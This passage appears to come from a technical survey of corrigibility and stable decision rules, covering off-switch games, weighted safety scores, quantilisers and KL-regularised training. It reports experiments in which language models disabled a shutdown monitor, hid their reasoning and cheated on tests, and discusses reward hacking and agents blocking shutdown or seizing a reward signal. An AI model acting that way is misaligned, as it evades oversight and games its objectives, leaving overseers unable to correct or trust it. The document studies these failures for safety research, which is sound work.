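Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a robot that learns a human's utilities from the human's choices. They prove that if the human is imperfect, the robot will stay under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about those utilities, though this condition is not sufficient. They also show that a person forced to choose between options they cannot compare will look irrational to the robot, which weakens its reason to defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches similar conclusions about uncertainty but assumes that both sides know the robot's prior, which it concedes is unlikely in practice.

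Benavoli and colleagues also propose giving shutdown instructions strict priority, so that no amount of success at a task can compensate for evading one. Errors in the task's utilities then can't reverse the agent's choice to obey. But strict priority creates a new discontinuity, because even a difference of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in the probability of obeying outweighs everything else. A tiny error in the agent's beliefs about which action obeys the instruction can therefore change what it does.

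*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses large but finite weights instead. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. It scores +1 for deferring and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off. The agent therefore has a reason to defer however often the human errs, unlike in the original off-switch game.

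Suppose the weights are 25, 14, 13, 12 and 1, the task score lies between −1 and 1, and any irreversible effect incurs the full penalty of 1. Nayebi's formulas then give margins of 10 for deferring, 12 for telling the truth and 10 for avoiding irreversible effects. Changing the human's error rate from 0.9% to 1.1% does not change whether the agent defers.

Nayebi also proves a bound for agents that learn these scores imperfectly. If the learned total is within ε₁ of the true one in every possible history, and the agent's plan falls short of the best by at most ε₂, the probability of a safety failure in a single step is at most

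(ε₂ + 4ε₁)(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃),

where the Δs are the three margins. This applies the rule x ≤ L/m to each kind of failure and adds the results. With ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.01, the bound is about 1.4%.

However, ε₁ measures the error after weighting. An error of 0.01 in the deference score becomes 0.25 when multiplied by its weight of 25, and the bound rises to about 29%. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't help, because it multiplies the error by ten too. The bound also requires the scores to be accurate in every history, which a low average error in training does not guarantee.

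The result for repeated decisions is much weaker. Each margin must exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and B is the largest possible total score in one step. Nayebi writes that suitable weights can meet this condition for γ up to 1/3 in the best case, and suggests clipping rewards for higher values. But the weight on avoiding irreversible effects is the smallest of the four safety weights, so its margin is less than B/4, and the condition fails whenever γ is 1/9 or more. At γ = 0.1, the bound multiplies the error by more than a billion over ten steps. Weights can therefore make deference robust in a single decision, but this proof gives little assurance about long tasks.

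### Rewarding an agent for accepting updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) modifies an existing goal so that the agent no longer gains by resisting changes to it. The method first gives the agent a way to refuse updates, including shutdown, without penalty. It then rewards each action by the value that action is predicted to have if the agent refused all updates, even if the agent accepts them. Finally, it adds a small bonus for accepting updates. The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it has no reason to protect its goal for later.

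Suppose an agent can walk straight to a target or first make a detour to press a button that blocks shutdown requests. If it refuses shutdown, the direct route is worth 10 and the detour is worth 9. A bonus of 0.1 for accepting shutdown makes the routes worth 10.1 and 9.1 if it accepts. The agent therefore walks straight to the target and accepts any shutdown request on the way.

Errors in the predicted values don't affect whether the agent accepts, because accepting and refusing use the same prediction and differ only by the bonus. But they do affect whether it presses the button, because the agent avoids the detour only if its predictions are accurate enough to detect the loss of 1. If the agent loses nothing by blocking updates, the two routes are equally good, and a tiny gain from blocking would reverse the choice, as in Carey's example. Hudson acknowledges that the method does not strictly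 discourage blocking updates when the agent loses nothing by it, and advises designers to ensure that interfering with updates always leaves the agent worse off.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their prompts. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases with the ordinary goal and 1% with the transformed one. Attempts to hide their reasoning fell from 17% to almost zero, though the models still cheated about 90% of the time. The results are good evidence that the transformation changes how models respond to oversight, but the experiment did not vary the size of the errors in the predicted values or how much the models would lose by disabling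 the monitor.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes making shutdown the agent's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. Designers would put the off switch behind a barrier that an agent could break through before it became dangerous. Conitzer's informal safety theorem assumes that designers can identify every dangerous combination of capabilities, that they test an agent of intermediate ability before building a dangerous one, that the agent shuts itself down immediately once it can, and that people then stop building stronger agents. The gap between breaking the barrier and becoming dangerous leaves room for small errors in estimating capabilities. It doesn't protect against a dangerous capability that nobody anticipated or a sudden jump in capabilities past the gap.

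### How much prior probability the truth needs

Other guarantees depend on the agent giving enough probability to the true model of the world. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that ranks its models of the world by posterior probability, keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. The agent sometimes defers to a trusted mentor, and always does so when that value is 0, the lowest possible.

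Cohen and Hutter prove that, with a suitable set of models and β close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. As long as the agent's set includes a model that matches the true world until the agent causes the event and gives no reward from then on, causing the event has a worst-case value of 0. Dogmatic priors trap AIXI through the same mechanism, but here avoiding unknown actions is useful.

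The true model must also stay in the set. The models outside it have a total probability below 1 − β, so the truth can drop out only if its posterior falls below 1 − β. If the truth starts with prior weight w, a standard argument about random processes shows that the probability of its posterior ever falling below a level α is at most

α/w.

The average of 1 divided by the truth's posterior, calculated under the truth, never rises above its starting value of 1/w, where w is the truth's prior. The probability of losing the truth therefore stays below δ if 1 − β is less than δw. If w is 0.001 and δ is 0.01, this condition requires β to exceed 0.99999.

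*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to screen actions. The system drops theories whose posterior is below a cutoff α, finds the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory, and rejects the action if that probability is above a limit. If α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ this highest probability is an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

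These conditions tolerate errors in the prior that are small as ratios. Halving the truth's weight w from 0.001 to 0.0005 only doubles the maximum probability of losing the truth, from 1% to 2%. But moving the whole 0.001 to other theories, a total variation distance of just 0.001, removes the guarantee, because no evidence can raise the probability of a theory that starts at zero. The bound weakens as w falls, and once w is at or below α, it no longer limits that probability of loss.

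Designers can't simply choose an extremely small α, because the system would then keep many far-fetched theories, any of which could make it reject a useful action. If the prior gives the true theory a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, as a universal prior would if the shortest program for that theory had 100 bits, a δ of 0.01 requires α below about 10⁻³².

A small change in belief can sharply change how Cohen and Hutter's agent values an action. Suppose β = 0.95, and an action is worth 0.9 under the agent's leading model and 0 under its only other model. If the leading model has a posterior of 0.951, the agent ignores the other model and values the action at 0.9. At 0.949, it includes both and values the action at 0. Cattaneo's alpha-cut rule avoids such jumps because it uses a credal set, which includes mixtures of its members, while the agent considers only the separate models. Bengio and colleagues' system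 also switches abruptly between accepting and rejecting an action, but this doesn't weaken its guarantee, because the actions it accepts are within the limit on harm whenever the bound is correct.

### Learning what people want

An agent may also have a slightly wrong model of how people's choices reflect what they want. Skalse and Abate studied this problem in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. They conclude that very mild errors in the assumed model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

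Suppose an agent assumes that a person chooses option A over option B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d/β)), where d is how much better A is and β measures how noisy the person's choices are. The person chooses A 50.5% of the time, so the agent infers that A is slightly better. But in 2% of cases the person picks the first option listed without reading either, and A is always listed first. In the remaining cases, the person chooses A only 49.5% of the time, so B is better. If the agent maximises expected utility, it will still choose A every time. The loss is small when β is small, but when β = 1,000, B is better by about 20.

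A small error about a person's patience can become a large error about what they value when the reward is delayed. Suppose a person discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step and is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a different reward in 100 steps. The later reward must be worth about 2.7 if received immediately. An agent that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 infers a value of about 7.5, so it would wrongly give up an immediate reward of 5 to get that reward immediately. However close the two discount factors are, the error grows without bound as the delay increases.

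An agent with a correct model of a perfectly rational person may still be uncertain about that person's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers cases in which every action that is best for one goal is also best for another. If the true goal has one best action and the rival goal has two, seeing the person take the shared action raises the probability of the true goal only from 1/2 to 2/3. A guarantee that assumes the agent knows the person's goal would fail here even though the model is correct.

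### Why the danger may be smaller than it looks

Exact ties are rare, and in the off-switch game the robot's choice is close to a tie only when the human's error rate (e) is close to the probability that the robot's action is harmful (h). If the robot estimates h at 20% and e is 1%, its estimate of e could be wrong by almost 19 percentage points without changing its choice. Learning may bring the robot closer to the switching point, because h usually falls as it gains experience. But if its beliefs are accurate, it stops deferring only once it is more reliable than the human. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference as depending on the agent's calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy) and on its sources of information. An overconfident robot might therefore stop deferring much too early, but this would take a large error in its beliefs.

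Agents can also correct their mistaken beliefs. Bengio and colleagues prove that if observations are independent and come from the same distribution, and the true theory has positive prior weight, its posterior probability approaches 1 as observations accumulate. In the off-switch game, however, a robot can correct an underestimate of the human's error rate more easily than an overestimate. A robot that believes the rate is 0.9% when it is really 1.1% keeps deferring, so it can discover its mistake, although it would need around 10,000 decisions whose correct answers it later learns. A robot that makes the opposite mistake stops deferring and no longer sees the decisions that would correct it. Designers can avoid this by requiring the robot to defer occasionally.

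Serious harm creates large decision gaps, which is the best reason for optimism. In the example, the harm was only −1, so a tiny error was enough to remove the human's veto. If the harm is −50, with the same probability of 0.01, acting at once is worth 0.49, and deferring is better unless the human errs more than a third of the time. If the harm is −1,000, acting is worth −9.01, so the robot would switch itself off rather than act without approval. It defers if the human errs less than about 9% of the time and shuts down otherwise. This protection doesn't require a precise estimate of the harm. A robot that estimates a harm of −1,000 as only −50 will still defer to any reasonably reliable human.

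## Smoothing the choice by randomising

An agent with finitely many actions can respond to its beliefs without jumping only if it sometimes acts at random, because the probability of an action, unlike the action itself, can change gradually. Suppose the continue-or-pause machine always continues at p = 0.09 and always pauses at p = 0.11. If its probability of continuing varies continuously with p, that probability must take every value between 1 and 0 in that range. It falls by 1 while p rises by 0.02, so its slope must be at least 50 in magnitude somewhere in the range. A gentler slope requires the machine to randomise over a wider range of beliefs.

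### Softmax choice

The best-known smooth rule comes from adding a bonus for randomness to the agent's objective. The entropy of a policy π is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a).

It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action, and log n if the agent picks uniformly among n actions. Let Q(a) be the expected utility of action a, and suppose the agent maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) + t H(π),

where the temperature t is a positive number that sets the size of the bonus. To find the best policy, define

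σ(a) = exp(Q(a)/t) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(Q(b)/t).

Taking logarithms gives Q(a) = t log σ(a) + t log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

t log Z − t KL(π, σ).

The KL divergence is zero if π = σ and positive otherwise, so σ is the only optimal policy. This policy is the softmax rule, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/t).

If the expected utilities of two actions differ by x, a softmax rule with temperature t chooses the better one with probability π = 1/(1 + exp(−x/t)). The derivative of π with respect to x is π(1 − π)/t. Since π(1 − π) is at most ¼, π changes by at most 1/(4t) per unit change in x.

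The softmax policy does at least as well on the combined objective as always taking the best action, which earns no bonus. The expected utility it gives up is therefore at most the bonus it earns, which is at most t log n.

For the machine, x = 1 − 10p. At t = 0.1, moving p from 0.099 to 0.101 lowers the probability of continuing only from about 0.525 to 0.475. At t = 0.5, the same move lowers it from about 0.505 to 0.495. But randomising always leaves some chance of taking the worse action. At t = 0.5, a machine that assigns harm a probability of 0.2 continues about 12% of the time, although continuing is worth −1.

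Smoothing does not keep the probability of harm below the 0.01 that the designer promised. With t = 0.1, the softmax machine exceeds this limit at both p = 0.099 and p = 0.101, where the probability of harm is about 0.052 and 0.048 respectively, and it continues to exceed the limit until p reaches about 0.124.

Softmax is safest when the bad action is much worse than the best one. At temperature t, an action that is worse by m gets exp(−m/t) times the best action's probability, or 0.000045 times for m = 1 and t = 0.1. But many bad actions can together be more likely than one good one. If a language model chooses among 100,000 tokens and all but one are worse than the best by 5t, each bad token has less than 1% of the best token's probability, but together they have more than 99.8% of the total.

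Lowering the temperature reduces these drawbacks but brings back the discontinuity. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the softmax policy approaches a uniform choice among the best actions as the temperature goes to zero. This limiting policy is discontinuous at ties.

Entropy is not the only possible bonus. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, subtract a penalty Ω(π) from the value of a policy and show that if Ω is strongly convex, the best policy is unique and Lipschitz continuous in the action values. One of their examples uses half the sum of the squared probabilities. With two actions and a penalty scaled by t, the probability of the better action is then

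½ + x/(2t),

up to a maximum of 1. At t = 0.5, the machine continues for certain if p is at most 0.05, never continues if p is at least 0.15, and randomises only in between. The slope can be twice as steep as softmax's at the same t, but a clearly worse action has no chance at all.

### Stability against optimality over many steps

Xu proves a version of the softmax bound for agents that act repeatedly. If two reward functions differ by at most δ at every state and action, the softmax policies for them differ in each state by a total variation distance of at most

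δ / (2t(1 − γ)).

The theorem assumes a discount factor γ below 1, compact sets of states and actions, and rewards and transitions that vary continuously. If the agent combines several reward models, the weights on them must stay fixed when the rewards change. Xu concedes that real training may violate this last condition.

The proof changes one step of the earlier argument about optimal action values. If the agent also earns the entropy bonus in later steps, t log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/t) replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation. Like the maximum, this expression changes by at most D if every Q changes by at most D, so action values still move by at most δ/(1 − γ). Softmax then multiplies the change by at most 1/(2t). The factor is 1/(2t) instead of 1/(4t) because two values can move in opposite directions, which doubles the change in their difference. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025)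 proves that at t = 1 the constant ½, half the value used in many earlier papers, holds in every standard norm and cannot be improved.

Geist and colleagues supply the other half of the calculation. Their general bound implies that the agent loses at most

t log n / (1 − γ)

of total discounted reward. Multiplying the two bounds gives δ log n / (2(1 − γ)²), which does not depend on t. Adjusting the temperature therefore improves one bound only by worsening the other.

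Randomising works well for a single decision between two actions. With δ = 0.001 and t = 0.05, the action probabilities move by at most 0.01 and the agent loses at most 0.035. Over a sequence of decisions with γ = 0.99, limiting the movement to 0.01 requires t = 5, which raises the bound on the loss to about 347. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn a total discounted reward above 100, so this bound guarantees nothing. An actual agent may do much better than either bound. But even a movement of 0.01 in each state can add up to a completely different history after a hundred steps.

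Geist and colleagues also bound how errors accumulate when an agent computes its policy by successive approximation, and the bound is the same with and without regularisation. They suspect that more random policies make some terms in the bound smaller, but they do not prove it.

### Evidence from trained language models

Xu's retraining runs do not test the theorem, because their listed settings contain no entropy bonus. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) observes that most recent work on training language models with automatically checked answers also leaves the bonus out.

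The size of the response space explains why. A language model adds one token at a time to its text, so without discounting, the total bonus over a response depends only on the probabilities of complete responses, and the optimal policy is a softmax over them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens per response, the log of the number of responses is about 11,500. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives a loss of this form, which grows with the length of responses and shrinks if many responses are optimal. If only one response is correct and earns a reward of 1, t must be below about 0.0000087 to keep the bound on the loss below 0.1. The stability theorem then gives no guarantee once the reward changes by 0.00002.

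Shen's experiments fit this account. In an artificial problem with 100,000 actions, the entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when only one was. In language model training with a constant coefficient on the bonus, entropy held steady at first but fluctuated drastically after step 200. Shen got better results by applying the bonus only to the more probable tokens and adjusting its size during training.

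The range of workable entropy coefficients is narrow. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B tolerates a coefficient of 0.001, but its entropy explodes at 0.005. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, a moderate bonus improved accuracy on a harder dataset but reduced it on an easier one. A coefficient of 0.1 caused a sudden drop on both.

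Without a bonus, entropy usually collapses. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how training concentrates probability on a few tokens, and finds that models with greater entropy collapse are also more poorly calibrated. *STARE* (2026) counters the collapse by reweighting individual tokens in the training signal whenever entropy drifts from a target. In a run of 5,000 steps, it held entropy near 0.3, and accuracy kept improving to the end. In a comparison on a smaller model, entropy fell below 0.2 under ordinary training. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two 16-bit number formats and found that the choice of format also affects entropy.

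However, training can become unstable as entropy rises. In *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model that processes text and images collapsed into a nonsensical exploit while its entropy rose sharply. Penalising entropy, rather than rewarding it, kept training stable.

Tests with noisy rewards measure how well the learning process copes with noise, not whether the choice rule is continuous. Suppose each reward of 0 or 1 flips at random with probability f. A correct answer then earns 1 − f on average and an incorrect one earns f, so correct answers still earn more as long as f is below ½. A maximiser's best policy stays the same even at f = 0.4, although the rewards have changed a lot. A softmax agent behaves as if its temperature were five times higher, because the gap between the average rewards has shrunk from 1 to 0.2. *Noisy Data is Destructive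 to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes earlier reports that training tolerates flipping 40% of rewards, and points out that real checkers follow fixed rules. Such a checker makes the same mistake every time, which can change which answer earns most. *VIMPO* (2026) found that randomly flipping 25% of rewards harmed both training methods it compared. These flips do not change the best policy, so the harm comes from the learning process.

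The experiments show that controlling entropy can prevent some training failures, but not that small changes in reward cause proportionally small changes in the trained policy. Xu's theorem does not cover methods that adjust the bonus during training, because it assumes that t is fixed.

### Quantilisers

Softmax depends on the agent's estimates of utility, so a large error in those estimates can still make a disastrous action likely. Jessica Taylor proposed a rule whose main guarantee holds despite such errors. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), motivates the rule with the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

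A quantiliser starts from a base distribution D over actions, such as the actions people take in demonstrations. It ranks the actions by a utility function U and samples from the top fraction q according to D. With q = 0.1, it picks at random from the 10% of what the demonstrators might have done that U ranks highest. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. If the demonstrators cause an accident in 1 case out of 1,000, this quantiliser causes one in at most 10 out of 1,000, even if U mistakenly ranks accidents highest.

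*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's guarantee. If U omits some costs but no benefits, and these hidden costs average at most k under D, then the quantiliser's true performance is at least its expected U minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. This guarantee can fail if U also omits benefits. For example, if one demonstrated action has a hidden benefit of a million and another has an equally large hidden cost, the average is zero, but the top fraction may contain only the costly action. Carey proves that when hidden effects are unlimited in both directions, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

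A quantiliser limits the damage from a jump without removing it. Suppose the base distribution continues and pauses equally often. With q = 0.8, the machine continues with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 below p = 0.1, and 0.375 above it. In general, two quantilisers with the same base distribution each leave out a fraction 1 − q of it, so they share at least 2q − 1. For q of at least ½, no change in U, however large, can therefore shift the action probabilities by more than

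1/q − 1

in total variation distance. For smaller q the shift can be complete. In Carey's version, the order of tied actions is arbitrary. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the probability among actions tied at the threshold in proportion to D, which settles what happens at the tie but not on either side of it.

Carey compared quantilisers with imitators and with agents trained to maximise a flawed score in three simulated tasks. The quantilisers beat the maximisers in all three. In the hopping task, the score rewarded a robot for leaning forward, and the maximiser learned to lean until it fell over. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 did much better than the imitator at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitators in a driving task and in video pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. The quantilisers learned from a limited number of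 demonstrations and only approximated the intended distribution.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking from a large heap of apples containing one rotten one, and raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Long tasks are also a difficulty. If the agent quantilises each step separately with q = ½, ten steps can make a disastrous sequence 1,024 times as likely as under the base distribution. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses doubt that the benefits of limiting optimisation in this way outweigh the drawbacks, because it restricts an agent's planning even where more optimisation would do no harm.

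Similar compromises help with flawed scores in practice. Developers often sample several responses and keep the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that as this selection gets stronger, true quality typically rises and then falls. Choosing among the samples by softmax weakens the selection. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this on robot control with 75 candidate actions. The unsteered policy completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better settings raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single temperature was best for both safety and success under every kind of scoring error.

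### Margins, memory and cautious defaults

A designer can also keep the choice deterministic and move the jump to a less harmful place. With a safety margin, the machine continues only if continuing looks better than pausing by at least 0.2, which means p is at most 0.08. The choice still jumps at 0.08, but if the machine's belief is off by less than 0.02, it never continues when the true probability of harm is above 0.1.

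A margin can also preserve the guarantee that fails under softmax. If the designer wants the probability of harm to stay below 0.01, and the machine's belief may be wrong by up to 0.001, the machine can be set to continue only when its estimate p is at most 0.008. The true probability is then at most 0.009 when it continues, and harm is impossible when it pauses. However, this sacrifices a lot of expected utility, as much as 0.92 when the machine pauses with p just above 0.008.

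Memory prevents rapid switching, as it did under the permissive rules, but again makes the action depend on the machine's history. Suppose a running machine stops when the probability of harm, p, rises above 0.12, and a paused one restarts when p falls below 0.08. There are now two jumps instead of one, and a running machine keeps running with p as high as 0.12. If the designer cares more about harm than about lost work, the machine can stop at 0.1 and restart only below 0.08. This still prevents rapid switching, and the machine never runs when it believes pausing is better.

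A cautious default sets what the agent does whenever its options are nearly tied. If the default is to pause, it amounts to a margin. If the machine instead asks its overseer whenever p is between 0.08 and 0.12, the jump at 0.1 is replaced by jumps at 0.08 and 0.12. This is an improvement if asking is an acceptable substitute for both continuing and pausing.

The following table gives the probability that the machine continues under each rule. The quantiliser again has an even base distribution.

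| Rule | p = 0.05 | p = 0.099 | p = 0.101 | p = 0.2 | Jumps at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected utility | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Softmax, t = 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.00005 | nowhere |
| Softmax, t = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.12 | nowhere |
| Squared penalty, t = 0.5 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 | nowhere |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.1 |
| Margin of 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

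### Whether continuity is the right aim

Continuity makes testing more informative. At t = 0.1, the softmax machine's probability of continuing changes by at most 25 times the change in p. If testers measure how often it continues at p = 0.15, they know the probability at p = 0.151 to within 0.025. A maximising machine may behave perfectly at every belief they test and differently at one in between. Continuity also limits the effect someone can have by slightly changing the agent's belief.

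Some jumps are desirable, though. When a hazard reading crosses its limit, operators want the machine to stop, and stopping with probability 0.525 is not enough. Randomising also lets an adversary succeed by repeating a request. If the machine continues 12% of the time at p = 0.2 and draws afresh for each request, someone who asks ten times succeeds at least once with probability 0.72.

Blending two safe actions can produce an unsafe one. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) considers a vehicle with an obstacle in the middle of its road. The vehicle can safely steer left or right. But if its steering angle varies continuously with its starting position, from left on one side of the road to right on the other, it will drive straight into the obstacle from some position in between.

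They prove a more general result. Suppose the possible starting positions include a ring around the obstacle, and the goal is a region without holes. Under a continuous policy, the ring remains an unbroken loop as it moves. A loop inside the goal can't surround the obstacle, so the ring would have to cross the obstacle to get there. Every continuous policy therefore causes a collision from some starting position.

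Zou and colleagues trained a policy whose steering can jump. A neural network proposes several steering distributions, and the policy uses the centre of the most probable one. In simulation, this policy avoided the obstacle when it started in the middle or one centimetre to either side, while a continuous policy failed. A real robot with a continuous policy also hit the obstacle when it started in the middle. Ordinary tests had missed the problem because the dangerous starting positions cover less than a centimetre.

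Neural networks with continuous outputs tend to create such blends automatically. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (2026) shows a network replacing a steep change in how much to withdraw from an investment fund with a gradual one over a thin band. Intermediate values are harmless for withdrawals but may be harmful for steering angles.

Randomising between actions avoids this problem if the agent commits to the result. A vehicle that chooses at random whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right gets past safely either way, and the probability of each choice can vary smoothly with the vehicle's starting position. If it chooses again every tenth of a second, the turns roughly cancel out and it drives straight ahead. Commitment is not enough when safety depends on what others do. Two vehicles approaching each other head-on are safe if both keep left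 or both keep right, but if each tosses its own coin, they collide half the time.

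## Keeping an agent close to a trusted policy

An entropy bonus pulls an agent towards choosing evenly among all its actions, which for a language model means random tokens. When developers train language models by reinforcement learning, they more often use a penalty that pulls the model towards a base policy π₀, usually the same model before this training. If R(y) is the reward for response y, the model maximises

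Σ π(y) R(y) − t KL(π, π₀),

where the positive number t sets the size of the penalty.

### What the penalty guarantees

The best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/t) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/t).

As with the softmax rule, the objective equals t log Z − t KL(π, π*), so it is largest when π = π*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. If π₀ is uniform, π* is the softmax rule. For any π₀, changing every reward by at most δ moves π* by at most δ/(2t) in total variation distance, as with softmax.

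Suppose the continue-or-pause machine has a base policy that continues 1% of the time. With t = 0.1, it continues with probability 0.011 at p = 0.099 and 0.009 at p = 0.101, so the probability of harm near the old switching point is about 0.001. But at p = 0.05, it continues with probability 0.6, and the probability of harm is 0.03, three times the designer's limit.

If the base policy gives a response zero probability, any policy that sometimes produces it has infinite divergence, so the response stays ruled out. Making an unlikely event likely has a finite cost. Raising its probability from q to p requires a divergence of at least

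p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

If an event has a base probability of one in a million under the trusted policy, making it certain requires a KL divergence of 13.8 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Making it happen half the time requires 6.2 nats, and making it happen 1% of the time requires only 0.08. Because the required divergence depends on the logarithm of the base probability, a limit on divergence gives weak protection against rare disasters. A limit of 10 nats keeps an event below 1% only if its base probability is below about 10⁻⁴³⁷.

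A penalty with bounded rewards gives a second kind of limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy makes any response at most exp(1/t) times as likely as it is under the trusted policy, which is about 22,000 times at t = 0.1.

### When the base policy is an imitation

These guarantees are relative to the base policy, which is usually a learned prediction of what trusted people would do. Training a predictor on their behaviour makes KL(trusted, base) small, but safety requires KL(agent, trusted) to be small. Suppose a trusted operator never continues, and the learned base policy continues with probability 0.001. KL(trusted, base) is then about 0.001. If the agent copies the base policy exactly, KL(agent, base) is zero but KL(agent, trusted) is infinite.

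Optimisation can greatly magnify such an error. Suppose the imitation gives probability 10⁻³⁰ to a response that the operator would never produce, and this response has reward 1 while all others have reward 0. With t = 0.01, the penalty lets the agent multiply the odds of this response by about 10⁴³, so the agent is almost certain to produce it. If the base policy were the operator's true policy, which differs from the imitation by only 10⁻³⁰ in total variation distance, the agent would never produce it.

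Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that an ideal Bayesian imitator always leaves room for this kind of amplification. Their imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted person acts and uses a universal prior, so each extra bit in a hypothesis's program halves its weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take a simple event that has never happened, such as reaching step 10¹².
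2. For every hypothesis about the person, there is another that agrees with it until this event, after which the person pursues nearly the highest possible reward.
3. The second program needs only Δ more bits, to describe the event, the reward function and the target value, and to search for a suitable policy. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
4. Until the event happens, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no data can change the ratio of their weights.
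5. When the event happens, reward-seeking hypotheses therefore have at least about a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's belief. Switching to the reward-seeking policy costs at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, for the rest of the agent's life.

If Δ were 100, the cost would be 69 nats. Over a million later actions, that averages 0.00007 nats per action.

Step 4 holds for any amount of training data. More data makes the imitation safer only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, "step 10²⁴" is hardly longer to write than "step 10¹²". They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

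The theorem shows that a policy with nearly maximal reward exists within the budget. For this policy to be dangerous, the reward must also be flawed so that high scores require bad behaviour, such as taking control of the reward signal, and the agent must be capable enough to find the policy. No computer can run the ideal imitator, and a neural network may generalise differently in unfamiliar situations.

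### The silent teacher

To test whether a real model leaves similar room for simple behaviour, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B served as the base policy and wrote the student's lines. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

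A fixed penalty per token worked badly. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning. The researchers therefore built a policy network that could not exceed a total divergence budget for the conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, but discarded one of those four because it had learned too little.

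The agents learned to leave the teacher's lines empty. This often led to an empty reply from the student, which scored a neutral 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies. The agents used most of their budget on the first few turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted more empty lines. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small for this, and the agent produced empty lines less reliably.

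GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | base, 84.7% | base, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | base, 88.7% | base, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower divergence per token, but empty lines were about as frequent for the 10-nat agent and more frequent for the 20-nat agent. Developers should therefore watch the total divergence over a task as well as the average per token.

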